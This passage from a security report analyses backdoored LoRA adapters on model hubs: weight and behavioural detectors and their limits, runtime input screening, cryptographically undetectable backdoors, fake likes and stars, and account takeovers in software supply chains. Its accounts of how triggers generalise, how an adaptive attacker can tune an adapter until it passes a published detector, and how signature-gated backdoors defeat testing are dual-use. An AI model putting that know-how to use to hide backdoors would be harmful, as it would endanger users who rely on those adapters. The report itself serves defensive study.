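- the overall size of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared strengths
- the strongest pattern's share of the total strength
- the entropy of the strengths, which is high when they are even and low when one dominates
- the kurtosis of the entries in BA, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest.

If an adapter's change has rank 4 and strengths 7, 1, 1 and 1, the strongest pattern has 70% of the total strength. The entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is each pattern's share, which comes to 0.94. Four equal strengths would give a largest share of 25% and an entropy of 1.39, so the first adapter is more suspicious than one with equal strengths.

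Five statistics for each of four matrices make 20 numbers per adapter. The detector rescales them so that each has the same average and spread across the training examples, then combines them by logistic regression:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₂₀x₂₀))

Here x₁ to x₂₀ are the rescaled statistics, and the researchers fitted the weights w and the constant b to 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. The score lies between 0 and 1, and the detector flags an adapter whose score reaches a threshold. If the scores of clean and poisoned adapters in a validation set did not overlap, the researchers set the threshold a quarter of the way from the highest clean score to the lowest poisoned score.

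Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues built a separate detector for each of three small base models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They tested each detector on 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters not used to build it, and each classified all 100 correctly. Combining statistics worked better than using any single one. Kurtosis alone came close for Llama, but for Qwen and Gemma the best single statistic ranked a poisoned adapter above a clean one only about 83% of the time.

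The test was easier than screening adapters on a real hub would be. The poisoned adapters used the same two triggers in training and testing, a rare string of letters and a short phrase. The clean test adapters came from four collections of examples that the detector had also trained on. All the adapters had rank 16. Most importantly, the researchers assumed that the attacker did not adapt to the detector. An attacker who can download a published detector can keep adjusting an adapter until it passes, just as the agent in JFrog's case could keep uploading.

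The detector also reads only four matrices in one layer, while most adapters in Kliukovkin's census changed all seven matrices in a layer. Lelle traced the backdoor in the security filter mainly to the three matrices the detector does not read, in the middle and later layers.

Lelle's work also suggests that weight statistics transfer poorly between models. One statistic measured how much the size of the change varied between matrices. It separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, but on one with 7 billion, it ranked a poisoned adapter above a clean one only 65% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. At that scale, the random starting point of training affected the statistic more than the poison did. A threshold set for rank 16 also failed at other ranks, catching no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagging every clean one at rank 32. A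 hub can read the rank and base model from the configuration file and use a different detector for each combination, but someone would have to train hundreds of clean and poisoned adapters to calibrate each detector.

### How often a flag would be right

A perfect score on 50 clean adapters says less about false alarms than it appears to. If the detector wrongly flags a share f of clean adapters, the chance of seeing no false alarm in 50 is (1 − f)⁵⁰. That chance only drops to 5% when

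f = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%

so the result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any false-alarm rate up to about 5.8%.

Suppose a hub has 100,000 adapters, of which 100 are poisoned, and the detector catches all 100. At a false-alarm rate of 5.8%, it also flags about 5,800 of the 99,900 clean ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags are correct. The table shows how that percentage changes with the false-alarm rate, and how many clean adapters a detector would have to check without a false alarm to establish each rate at 95% confidence.

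| False-alarm rate | Clean adapters flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Clean test adapters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8% | about 5,800 | 1.7% | 50 |
| 2.0% | about 2,000 | 4.8% | about 150 |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 50% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | about 10 | 91% | about 30,000 |

The true false-alarm rate may be much lower than 5.8%, but the experiment was too small to tell. The 3,000 clean adapters needed for even odds would also have to resemble the ones people upload, and laboratory adapters all trained with the same recipe do not.

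The harm done by wrong flags depends on what the hub does with flagged adapters. If it publicly accused their publishers or deleted their work, it would wrong more than 50 honest people for every attacker it caught. If it only left flagged adapters out of search results, users would lose about one good adapter in 17. But the share of poisoned adapters among those still visible would fall from 0.1% to about 0.006%, even if the detector also missed 5.8% of the poisoned ones. That is a good trade for users who have plenty of similar adapters to choose from, but a bad one for a wrongly flagged publisher, who has no way to appeal because a person looking at the same 20 numbers can't tell whether the flag was a mistake.

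### Testing behaviour

An inspector could run flagged adapters to see what they do, but could not try every possible trigger. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ five-word phrases, which would take about three million years to test at a million per second. Testing can only work if the backdoor also responds to inputs that resemble its trigger.

Lelle found that a near match to the trigger often works too. The security filter had learned to react to a reference to one numbered internet standard, but it also reacted to references to other standards in the same series 96% of the time. It reacted to similar-looking references from other organisations only 17% of the time on average. So an inspector needs to get close to the trigger but doesn't have to guess it exactly.

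Lelle's behavioural detector puts various phrases in front of known attacks and records how often each phrase makes the filter call them harmless. A high average success rate reveals a backdoor that many phrases set off, and a large gap between the most effective phrases and the rest reveals one that only a few set off. Among 34 adapters, the detector separated clean from poisoned perfectly when some of the phrases resembled the trigger. When none did, it caught 83–87% of the poisoned adapters without a false alarm. The same thresholds also worked on the larger Qwen model and on a small Llama model, unlike those for the weight statistics.

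Behavioural testing is therefore more practical for a hub with many base models, though 34 adapters are again too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. With a different trigger, built from common English words, no other type of phrase in the standard set produced a response, and the gap statistic failed completely. The filter was also a convenient test case because it has only two possible answers, one of them clearly wrong. If an adapter writes software or gives medical advice, the inspector has to both provoke a harmful answer and recognise it.

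Obidov and Guo (2026), in *LoRAScan*, gave up on judging adapters and tried to screen individual inputs while the model runs. At each matrix that an adapter changes, the thin matrix A first reduces the data for every word, or piece of a word, to r numbers. A trigger tends to make these numbers very large at a few positions in the text. If M is the largest value in a prompt and m is the average, LoRAScan's score for that matrix is

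s = M ln(1 + M/m)

A prompt with a peak of 10 and an average of 1 scores 24, while one with values of 10 throughout scores 7. Before using the adapter, the defender runs a small set of ordinary prompts through it, picks the 5% of matrices whose scores vary least, and sets a limit based on the normal range of those scores. The program then adjusts each new prompt's scores for what is normal at each of those matrices, and refuses the prompt if the average exceeds the limit.

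On a benchmark of 75 backdoored adapters for five base models, LoRAScan rejected 98.49% of malicious inputs and wrongly rejected few clean ones. It needs no examples of backdoors and lets people keep using a suspicious adapter, so a false alarm blocks one question rather than the whole adapter. But users have to run it themselves on every prompt, and it needs A as a separate matrix, so it can't be used on a model with the adapter already merged. About one malicious input in 66 still got through, which may be enough for an attacker who can send the trigger as often as they like, although the refusals would at least warn the defender. As with the other methods, it is unclear what happens when users combine several adapters.

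### Backdoors that no test can find

These detectors all depend on some carelessness in the backdoor, such as a dominant pattern in the weights or a response to near misses. In 2022 the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Michael P. Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that an attacker can, under certain assumptions, avoid leaving any such clue. They call a backdoor undetectable if, for every test D that runs in a feasible (polynomial) amount of time, the difference

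|Pr[D flags a backdoored model] − Pr[D flags a clean model]|

is negligible. This means that it shrinks faster than 1/nᶜ for every constant c as the attacker uses a longer secret key, of length n. No such test does noticeably better than a coin toss.

Their first theorem is about inspectors who can send a model inputs and read its outputs but can't see the weights. It uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a check to the model that treats one part of the input as a message and another as its signature, and changes the output only if the signature is valid. Triggering the backdoor without the key would require forging a signature, so an inspector can't find it by testing inputs. Even someone who has seen the backdoor triggered many times can't produce a new trigger. The theorem applies to any classifier and assumes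 only that secure digital signatures exist.

An inspector with access to the weights might find the signature check, because models don't normally contain one. The second theorem holds even if the inspector has the complete weights and the training data, but it covers a far narrower class of models. These models use a technique called random Fourier features, in which the first layer consists of random numbers and training adjusts only what comes after. The attacker draws those random numbers from a distribution with a secret structure and then trains the model honestly. Telling these numbers from ordinary random ones would require solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple type of neural network with random weights, assuming that another statistical problem, sparse principal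 component analysis, is hard.

Neither theorem establishes that a LoRA adapter can hide a backdoor from someone who reads its weights. Both of the adapter's matrices are trained, although A usually starts from random numbers, and it is unclear whether a signature check would fit into a rank-16 change to an existing model. Detectors may therefore keep working against the backdoors that attackers actually build, particularly those copied from published research. But if secure signatures exist, no amount of outside testing can prove that an arbitrary model is free of backdoors. For the models in the second theorem, a hub could block the attack by choosing the random numbers itself and repeating the training, but this requires the publisher's data and much more computing than scanning the finished file.

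## Likes, downloads and rankings

Few people test an adapter before using it, but almost everyone can see how many others have liked or downloaded it. Such a rating system pools users' experience, so a newcomer doesn't have to try everything. It works if enough people rate each item, they can observe the quality in question, and they are real people giving their own opinions. Likes on a model hub fall short in all three respects. More raters and stricter account checks could help with the shortage of ratings and the fake ones, but users still couldn't see a backdoor.

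### Most models have almost no likes

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, collected the records of 2.67 million public models on Hugging Face in February 2026. They excluded models less than 180 days old, because these had little time to attract users, and models smaller than 300 MiB, because small repositories often contained no model files. Of the 967,002 models left, 93% had one like or none, and only 66,909 had two or more.

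Two likes were therefore enough to put a model in the top 7%. A publisher can get two likes from friends, and an attacker can get them by opening two accounts.

Even genuine likes carry little information. A like is a single click, and Hugging Face has no dislike button. The count also doesn't show how many people tried the model, so two likes from ten users look the same as two from ten thousand. The number of downloads doesn't reliably fill that gap, because it counts requests to Hugging Face's servers, not people. Lambert and Brand also had to filter out unexplained spikes before they could use the older download figures.

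Likes and downloads also rank models differently. Among the 66,909 models in Wu's final sample, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.36, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Sayed and Schuldt, 2025) lists some extreme cases from September 2025. OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, had 8.1 million downloads in 30 days and 218 likes in total. Meta's Llama 3 8B had 2.1 million downloads over the same period and 6,332 likes in total.

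Lower-precision copies, such as most GGUF files, get fewer likes than their use would suggest. They made up 14.7% of the most-liked tenth of models in Wu's data and 31.1% of the least-liked four fifths, but the two shares were nearly equal when the researchers ranked models by downloads. Users probably like the original model instead, so the third-party conversion they run goes largely unrated.

Wu's size filter set a minimum of 300 MiB, which removed most adapters, since the median file for an 8-billion-weight model in Kliukovkin's census was about half that size. The census has data on downloads but not likes. By Kliukovkin's fitted curve, the 100th of the 500 most downloaded adapters for Llama 3.1 8B had about 5.5% as many downloads as the first. The figure was about 2% for Qwen3 8B, and it would be 1% under Zipf's law, a common pattern in popularity data. Users are therefore spread over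 many adapters, so each has few potential raters.

For models in general, Kahana and colleagues found that more than 90% receive at most 15 downloads a month. If all 15 came from people who tried the model, and one in 50 of them left a like, the first like would take more than three months. Meanwhile, a hub that sorts listings by popularity will send most visitors to the few models that already have likes.

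### What popular models have in common

Wu and colleagues compared the most popular tenth of their sample with the least popular 80% on 31 features, such as file formats, tags and the contents of the model card. The two groups differed most consistently in their model cards. When popularity was measured by downloads, the median card had 451 words for popular models and 234 for unpopular ones. The cards of popular models also contained more code examples and more links to papers and source code.

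The researchers trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict a model's popularity from these features, none of which required running the model. Given one popular and one unpopular model, it ranked the popular one higher 86% of the time when popularity was measured by downloads and 85% when it was measured by likes. Card length was the most useful feature, but this does not show that a longer card makes a model popular, since publishers of popular models have more reason to write a good card.

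Popularity is not a reliable guide to performance either. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) found only weak or very weak correlations between the popularity of Hugging Face models and their measured performance. After the researchers fine-tuned the models for the test tasks, the correlation became slightly negative. Hugging Face's default ranking also doesn't filter out adapters made for the wrong base model. *Audit Before You Merge* found its 80 adapters through searches that used this ranking, and only six passed. Users can notice poor performance and incompatibility, so ratings should be better at exposing these faults than hidden ones.

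### Faults that users cannot see

Ratings have worked well where buyers can recognise a bad purchase. In a field experiment that Paul Resnick and colleagues published in 2006, an established eBay dealer sold matched lots of vintage postcards, some through the dealer's usual account, which had a long record of positive feedback, and others through new accounts with almost no record. Buyers paid about 8% more to the established account. In a smaller follow-up, one or two negative ratings made no measurable difference to the prices new accounts received.

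The premium gives an eBay seller a reason to stay honest, because cheating one buyer risks the extra income from later sales. This depends on the buyer noticing. Someone who orders a postcard can see whether it arrived and matches the photograph, so a cheated buyer will almost always know and can report it.

Users of a backdoored adapter may see nothing wrong for years. Bayes' rule gives the value of their praise as evidence:

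odds that it is faulty, after the praise = odds before × P(no incident if faulty) / P(no incident if sound)

Suppose a sound adapter never causes an incident, and a faulty one causes one in a fraction p of uses. The chance that a faulty adapter gets through n uses without an incident is then

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If the fault appears once in a million uses, there is a 99% chance that 10,000 uses will pass without incident. Someone who gave the adapter a 1% chance of being faulty should then lower that estimate to 0.99%. Halving the odds would take about 693,000 uses without incident. The table shows how quickly the evidence weakens as the fault becomes rarer.

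| Fault appears once in | Chance of no incident in 10,000 uses | A 1% suspicion falls to |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 uses | 0.005% | almost zero |
| 10,000 uses | 37% | 0.37% |
| 100,000 uses | 90% | 0.91% |
| 1,000,000 uses | 99% | 0.99% |

High ratings are therefore good evidence that an adapter has no common faults, but almost no evidence that it has no rare ones. The calculation also overstates how well ratings detect faults, because it assumes that users recognise and report every incident. If one user in ten recognises the fault, and one in ten of those reports it, a fault that appears once in a million uses produces one complaint per 100 million uses.

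It also assumes that users might come across the trigger by chance. If the trigger is one company's name, ordinary users will never type it, so their praise is not evidence that the adapter is safe for that company. Similarly, browser extensions that spied on their users have kept high ratings because they also did what they promised.

### One attacker, many accounts

In a Sybil attack, one person controls many accounts in a system that treats each account as a separate participant. In 2002 John Douceur, a computer scientist at Microsoft, proved that these attacks are almost always possible unless a trusted authority issues the identities.

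Suppose there is no such authority, and every new participant has to solve a puzzle that takes an ordinary laptop one minute. An attacker with ρ times a laptop's computing power can solve ρ puzzles in that minute, and so pass as ρ participants. The puzzles limit the number of identities an attacker can create only if everyone has to solve them at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can solve them one after another and create unlimited identities. A single laptop could create 657 in 11 hours.

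Requiring existing members to vouch for newcomers doesn't stop one person from creating many accounts, because an attacker who controls enough accounts to meet the requirement can admit as many more as they like. Douceur concluded that a system without a central authority could prevent these "Sybil attacks" only under unrealistic conditions, in which participants have similar resources and are all tested at the same time.

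The theorem doesn't rule out a solution for Hugging Face, which issues all its accounts and so could act as the authority. It could require a phone number or passport from everyone who wants to leave a like. That would make fake accounts more expensive, but it would discourage honest raters, who are already scarce, and it wouldn't stop real people from selling their likes.

### The fake OpenAI release

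The Open-OSS/privacy-filter case shows that fake popularity can help a malicious file spread widely. The repository imitated Privacy Filter, an OpenAI release. Its publisher copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation, but added instructions to run a script that installed a password-stealing program on Windows.

On 7 May 2026 the repository ranked first on Hugging Face's trending list. The security company HiddenLayer reported that it had reached about 244,000 downloads, or nearly four a second, and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considered both figures "almost certainly artificially inflated".

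The account names were the best evidence that the likes were fake. Of the 667 accounts, 504 had names consisting of a first name, a surname and some digits, and another 153 had names consisting of an adjective, a noun and some digits. A real person can have a name like that, but it is unlikely that 657 of 667 real people would.

The ratio of likes to downloads, one to 366, would not have looked suspicious. It was close to the ratio for Llama 3 8B in Sayed and Schuldt's list, though the Llama figure covers a month of downloads. The fake downloads also made it impossible to tell from the count how many people had downloaded the file and might need a warning.

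Some of the accounts also followed another publisher, anthfu, who had uploaded six repositories containing a nearly identical malicious script on 24 April. Hugging Face removed Open-OSS/privacy-filter after HiddenLayer reported it. By then, its false popularity had put it above every genuine model on the trending list.

A trending list is particularly easy to exploit because it has to favor sudden growth. An attacker with enough accounts can time hundreds of likes to arrive in the same hour, while a legitimate model may take months to build a following.

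### Fake stars on GitHub

GitHub, the largest site for sharing source code, has a similar problem with stars, its equivalent of likes. He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, searched records of 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024. Their program, StarScout, looked for accounts that starred a single repository and did almost nothing else, and for groups of at least 50 accounts that acted together on at least ten repositories, giving each one 25 or more stars within 30 days.

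StarScout marked 6.0 million stars as suspicious. To avoid accusing projects that had attracted only a few fake accounts, the researchers kept a repository only if suspected fakes made up more than a tenth of all its stars and, in at least one month, numbered more than 50 and made up more than half of the stars it received. This left 18,617 repositories and about 301,000 accounts.

There is no certain way to tell whether a star is fake, so the researchers checked their results indirectly. StarScout found 81% of the repositories in a known malware campaign. About 90% of the repositories it flagged had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025, compared with 5% of a random sample. It may have flagged some of the remaining repositories wrongly.

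Suspected fake-star campaigns were rare until 2022 and surged in 2024. In July 2024, they affected 16.7% of repositories that gained at least 50 stars that month. If malicious publishers buy stars more often than honest ones, a sudden rise in popularity should make a user more suspicious.

Most of the repositories that disappeared had names suggesting pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and He and colleagues infer that many contained malware. One repository had 111 stars, of which at least 109 were probably fake, and its code stole cryptocurrency. Among the repositories still online, AI-related projects were the largest category after spam and phishing.

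Buying stars did not bring lasting attention. A 1% increase in fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the next month and 0.03% more the month after, compared with 0.36% and 0.15% for the same increase in real stars. After two months, fake stars were associated with fewer real stars. These correlations may not be causal, since an inexperienced developer might both buy stars and run a poor project.

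If a repository loses its appeal in two months, that should discourage a startup that wants a lasting community, but it hardly matters to someone spreading malware who needs a few victims this week. Of the repositories with fake campaigns, 84% were active for less than ten days.

Only 78 of the 18,617 repositories are known to have reached GitHub's trending page, but the available archive covers just five programming languages, so the count misses some. He and colleagues credit GitHub's ranking method with filtering out most fake popularity. Many campaigns may also have bought too few stars to reach the page, since sellers commonly offer them in batches of 50 or 100.

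### Bought reviews on Amazon

Real customers can leave fake ratings. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) examines Amazon sellers who paid customers to leave five-star reviews. The sellers recruited them in private Facebook groups. On a typical day in 2020, the researchers found about 23 such groups, averaging 16,000 members each. The customer bought the product, posted the review and received a refund from the seller. For about 15% of products, the seller also offered an extra payment, averaging $6.24.

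The researchers followed about 1,500 of these products. After recruitment began, average weekly ratings rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, the number of new reviews nearly doubled, and sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20. Part of the increase in sales came from the paid reviewers' own purchases. The researchers also used a temporary change in Amazon's policy to isolate the effect of manipulated ratings on sales, and found that it was large.

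Once sellers stopped buying fake reviews, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%. For products less than 60 days old, more than a fifth of ratings were one-star two months later. These results count against a suggestion by some economists that makers of good but unknown products might buy fake reviews to get noticed. Buying reviews would then be a signal of quality in Spence's sense, and the reviews might be harmless or even useful.

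Amazon removed many of the fakes, but slowly. It eventually deleted 43% of the reviews for these products, compared with 23% for similar products whose sellers the researchers had not seen buying reviews. The median time to deletion was 53 days, but half of the recruitment campaigns lasted six days or less. The products kept most of their gain in search ranking for at least two months after recruitment ended.

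Disappointed Amazon customers partly corrected the ratings by writing one-star reviews, because they could see that the product was poor. Users of an adapter with a hidden backdoor would not notice it, so they would have no reason to write such reviews. Fake praise for the adapter could therefore last as long as the accounts that posted it, and honest users who liked the adapter's visible work would add praise of their own.

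### Can a hub repair its ratings?

A hub could give more weight to raters with an established history. For GitHub, He and colleagues suggest this, along with ignoring stars from suspicious accounts without telling their owners. If a new account's like counted for a hundredth as much as an ordinary like, 657 new accounts would have added fewer than seven likes to Open-OSS/privacy-filter.

If likes were weighted by account age, attackers would need older accounts, and many already have them. The GitHub accounts that acted in groups had been active for about as long as those of ordinary users who star repositories. About 15% of accounts in fake campaigns had a realistic mix of activity, including repositories and code of their own, though some of these may have belonged to innocent users. Weighting by age would also reduce the influence of newcomers on a hub where most models already have no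 more than one like. And a long history of honest likes doesn't make someone better at noticing a backdoor.

Connections between accounts may be harder to fake than their individual histories. A researcher explained in Nautilus that Amazon sellers who buy reviews have to use a fairly small pool of reviewers, so their products form unusual clusters. HiddenLayer found a similar overlap between the accounts that liked Open-OSS and those that followed anthfu. But a cluster appears only after an attacker has used the same accounts several times, and StarScout requires at least ten repositories for its group pattern. An attacker who opens new accounts for every campaign creates much less overlap, although the accounts' lack of history may show that they are fake.

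A model hub could also count only likes from people who have used the adapter. On Amazon, "verified purchase" labels did not stop fake reviews, because the paid reviewers had bought the products. A usage requirement would be even easier to evade on a model hub, where downloads are free and a program can make thousands of them.

Evidence of lasting use is harder to fake. He and colleagues found 738 published software packages linked to repositories with fake stars, and 70% of those packages had no other published package depending on them. A hub could count the projects that build on an adapter. That count would also need protection from spam, since Lambert and Brand found that spam caused a sudden rise in derivative models in June 2024, even though they had excluded models with five downloads or fewer.

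Companies that run adapters for paying customers have better records of use because they see actual requests. Kliukovkin cites one service where five of the more than a thousand adapters on offer received more than 70% of the requests for a base model. Publishing such figures would show which adapters people rely on, but would give little information about the many that run on private computers. Tracking those would require the software to report usage to the hub, which users with confidential work have good reason to refuse. Verified users are also no better at seeing hidden faults than unverified ones.

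Delaying the ranking of new repositories is the most promising way to keep malicious files off the front page. A hub could keep a new repository in its search results but exclude it from the trending list for, say, 30 days. Suppose someone discovers each malicious repository after ten days on average, with the same chance of discovery at any time. Then 93% would remain undiscovered after 18 hours, the time Open-OSS took to reach the top, but only 5% would remain undiscovered after 30 days.

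The real benefit would be smaller, because people discover malicious files partly by coming across them, and fewer people would see them during the delay. An attacker could also upload a harmless file, wait a month and then replace it, as Mir2k did with the templates in November. The hub would therefore have to attach likes to a particular version and restart the waiting period after any important change. Honest publishers would lose the attention that new releases get, and those who fix bugs often would lose it repeatedly.

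Hubs can also use fake popularity as a warning. He and colleagues recommend using suspicious stars to decide where to look for malware. The security company Socket has built their detector into a service that warns customers about the software they use, and it produced alerts for 283 of two million lists of software components. On Hugging Face, hundreds of likes within hours from accounts with similar names could prompt an immediate inspection. The hub should not delete a repository on that evidence alone, because anyone could then remove a competitor's model by buying likes for it.

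These measures would make it harder for an attacker to reach a large audience quickly, but a thousand satisfied users would still not be good evidence that an adapter has no backdoor. The measures would also place some burden on unknown publishers. A hub could reduce the burden by exempting established publishers from the delay, but it would need a reliable way to recognise them, since Open-OSS attracted users by imitating an established publisher.

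## Publisher identity, signatures and account takeovers

An established publisher seems safer than an unknown one because it has more to lose. Users who learn that a publisher has hidden malware in an adapter will avoid everything else under that name. Economists have worked out how valuable a name must be for this threat to keep its owner honest, and the names behind most free adapters probably aren't valuable enough. The threat also doesn't deter an attacker who has bought or stolen the name, because the attacker wouldn't suffer if users stopped trusting it.

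### What a good name is worth

Klein and Leffler (1981) show in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* that, when buyers' only sanction is to stop buying, a seller keeps its promise if and only if the future rent it would lose by cheating is worth more than the gain. Rent is the surplus a seller earns on each sale by charging more than its costs, so a seller whose price just covers its costs loses nothing when customers leave.

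Future rent counts for less than money today. At an interest rate i, a rent of R a year, for ever, has a present value of

R/(1 + i) + R/(1 + i)² + R/(1 + i)³ + … = R/i

If G is the gain from one betrayal, the publisher therefore stays honest while

R/i > G

Suppose a publisher's name earns $100 a year and the interest rate is 10%. The name is then worth $1,000. A betrayal that brings in $5,000, about what the fake Qwen2 campaign earned, pays five times as much as staying honest. Honesty would pay more only if the name earned over $500 a year.

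Even that figure assumes that users are certain to find out immediately. If they have only a one in ten chance of discovering the betrayal, the expected loss falls to a tenth of R/i, and the name must earn more than 5,000 a year. Delay also weakens the threat. *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (Shapiro, 1982) shows that reputation works imperfectly because it rewards quality only after a lag. *Reputation and Product Quality* (Rogerson, 1983) found that good firms still end up with more customers when buyers judge quality imperfectly, because fewer of their customers leave dissatisfied. A backdoored adapter that does its advertised job well would lose hardly any users through dissatisfaction.

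In Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983), high-quality goods sell for more than they cost to make. The premium deters sellers from cutting quality and compensates them for building a reputation. A free adapter has no price, so its publisher's reward has to come from Buzz, donations, job offers or the pleasure of being known. Alibaba has a large business to protect when it releases a Qwen model. A hobbyist's name brings in little, and the hobby may not last. If there is an even chance each year that the hobbyist gives up, a reputation that brings in 100 a year is worth only about 83 today, at a 10% discount rate.

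Most hobbyists would not spread malware for 5,000, even if the formula implies they would, but they might sell their account to someone who would. If the account is worth 1,000 to an honest publisher and 5,000 to an attacker, both gain from a sale at any price in between, and a publisher who is tired of a project may not ask why the buyer wants it.

### Starting again under a new name

Losing a name is a penalty only if the owner can't easily replace it. Opening an account on a model hub takes minutes, so a publisher caught misbehaving can return as a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick (2001) analysed this problem in *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms*. Users can't tell an honest newcomer from an offender with a fresh account, so if they treat all newcomers well, offenders lose nothing by starting again. Cooperation can survive if newcomers put up with poor treatment until they have built a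 record.

Friedman and Resnick model a game in which many players repeatedly meet at random, have finite lives, can change their names and occasionally make mistakes. They prove that no equilibrium in this game sustains significantly more cooperation than one in which newcomers pay dues. Some distrust of unknown publishers is therefore unavoidable as long as names are free, although it burdens people who have done nothing wrong.

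The dues also have to be at least as large as an attacker's gain from a betrayal. Otherwise, the attacker can betray users, pay again under a new name and still profit. But an honest newcomer has to pay the same dues and will not pay more than the name will be worth. In the example above, a hobbyist would pay at most 1,000, which would not deter an attacker who gains 5,000 each time.

Evidence from npm, the main registry for sharing JavaScript code, suggests that newcomers reach fewer people. EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study* (2026) reports an analysis by the data company Databricks of about 5,400 malicious packages published between December 2025 and October 2026. Attackers had created 93% of the packages themselves, and these had almost no audience. The other 7% were legitimate packages that attackers had taken over, and they accounted for more than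 99% of the downloads exposed to risk. The download figures are monthly snapshots for each package, so they measure possible reach, not infections.

A hub could charge for publisher names, or give each person one free name that they can never replace. A fee would shut out some hobbyists. Limiting each person to one name requires an authority that can tell people apart, which is the condition in Douceur's theorem for preventing Sybil attacks. Neither option protects established names from takeover, and attackers have plenty of reason to want them.

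### Names that owners gave away or sold

In 2018 the npm package event-stream had close to two million downloads a week, and its author, Dominic Tarr, no longer used it. A stranger with the username right9ctrl offered to maintain it, and Tarr handed over the publishing rights. That September the new maintainer made event-stream depend on a little-known package called flatmap-stream. A version of flatmap-stream published on 5 October contained malicious code.

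Like a backdoor that activates only on its trigger, the code acted only inside Copay, a Bitcoin wallet, where it tried to steal the keys to large balances. It went undetected for 46 days, until a developer investigating a warning about an outdated function found it.

The Great Suspender, a Chrome extension that saved memory by suspending unused tabs, had more than two million users when its developer sold it to an undisclosed buyer in June 2020. The buyer acquired the extension's ratings and installed copies along with the software. In October, Chrome automatically delivered an update that let the new owner load code from an outside server. Some users warned about it within weeks, but Google did not disable the extension until February 2021.

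### A reputation built for an attack

The attack on XZ Utils took much longer to prepare. This compression software is part of most Linux systems, and in 2021 it had one overworked maintainer, Lasse Collin. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful changes that year. Other accounts, probably controlled by the same people, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to accept help. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and, in February 2024, released a version with a backdoor that could let the attackers run commands on a computer through SSH, the standard system for remote login.

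The backdoor ran only commands digitally signed with the attackers' secret key. Goldwasser and colleagues used the same principle in their first theorem. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, exposed the backdoor after 34 days, having noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. The backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems, including Debian and Fedora, but not their widely used stable releases.

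Jia Tan had built a good record for more than two years before the attack. That record could not distinguish the attacker from an honest contributor, because both would have behaved the same way until then. A hub that gave publishers privileges after a year of harmless uploads would still give them to an attacker willing to wait a year.

Luck helped expose the malicious code in both XZ and event-stream, but it would help less with adapters. The event-stream code used an outdated function, which triggered a warning, and the XZ code did extra work that slowed logins. A backdoored LoRA adapter needs no outdated functions and does exactly as much arithmetic as a clean one of the same shape.

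### Stolen accounts

Someone who steals an account can use the reputation its owner built. In December 2024 an employee of the security company Cyberhaven received an email that appeared to come from Google's extension store, followed the link and authorised a malicious application to manage the company's Chrome extension. Multi-factor authentication was on, but the authorisation did not trigger it. Early on Christmas Day, the attackers published an update that stole login data. Cyberhaven noticed about 22 hours later and removed the update within the hour. The extension had around 400,000 users, and the same campaign hit dozens of other extensions.

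A similar email fooled Josh Junon, who maintained several of the most widely used packages on npm. On 8 September 2025, attackers used his account to add cryptocurrency-stealing code to at least 18 packages, which together had over two billion downloads a week. Check Point (2025) called the attack the largest of its kind in npm's history. According to Expert Insights' *Massive Supply Chain Breach Hits npm*, security researchers detected it in under an hour, and the attackers made about $500.

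The Shai-Hulud worm followed a week later. It stole publishing credentials from developers who installed an infected package, then used them to publish infected versions of those developers' own packages. According to VentureBeat (2026), the outbreak started with one phished account and reached more than 500 packages. Such a worm makes the usual advice to prefer known publishers risky, because each new victim gives it another known publisher's account to publish from.

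Attackers also target individual maintainers. In March 2026, attackers took over the npm account of the main maintainer of axios, a package with roughly 100 million weekly downloads. The malicious version they published stayed up for just under three hours, according to United Nations University's *When Trust Becomes a Weapon*. Adventures in Nodeland, a newsletter by a Node.js maintainer, describes a campaign in which attackers approached many developers of widely used packages and tried to get them to install fake "review software".

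The most important npm attack of 2026 was probably ChainDrop, a descendant of Shai-Hulud that struck on 4 August. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026), written for the security company StepSecurity, reconstructs the attack. The attacker controlled the GitHub account of Jared Wray, who maintained keyv, a data storage package with over 150 million weekly downloads. GitHub, which also runs npm, hosted the package's source code and its automated release process. The attacker added malware to the code, disguised the change as an ordinary release and let the automated process publish it.

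That version of keyv appeared at 09:35 UTC. The first public alarm came at 10:17, and npm restored a safe version around 11:15. Meanwhile, the worm was using stolen credentials to publish itself elsewhere, and by 13:20 it had infected 444 packages and 2,212 versions. Two days later, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages* (2026) gave a lower count of over 1,300 versions, with a combined two billion monthly downloads, which is close to StepSecurity's figure of more than 450 million a week. The number of people who installed the malware will be far lower than these download counts, since many projects stay on older versions. For example, a project that asks for version 5 of keyv does not automatically get version 6.

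| Case | How the attackers gained trust | Time to detection | Normal reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| event-stream, 2018 | Volunteered to maintain it | 46 days | Nearly 2 million downloads a week |
| The Great Suspender, 2020 | Bought the extension | Several weeks, then months until removal | Over 2 million users |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | Contributed for over two years | 34 days | Part of most Linux systems, but caught in test versions |
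| Cyberhaven, 2024 | Phished an employee | About 22 hours | About 400,000 users |
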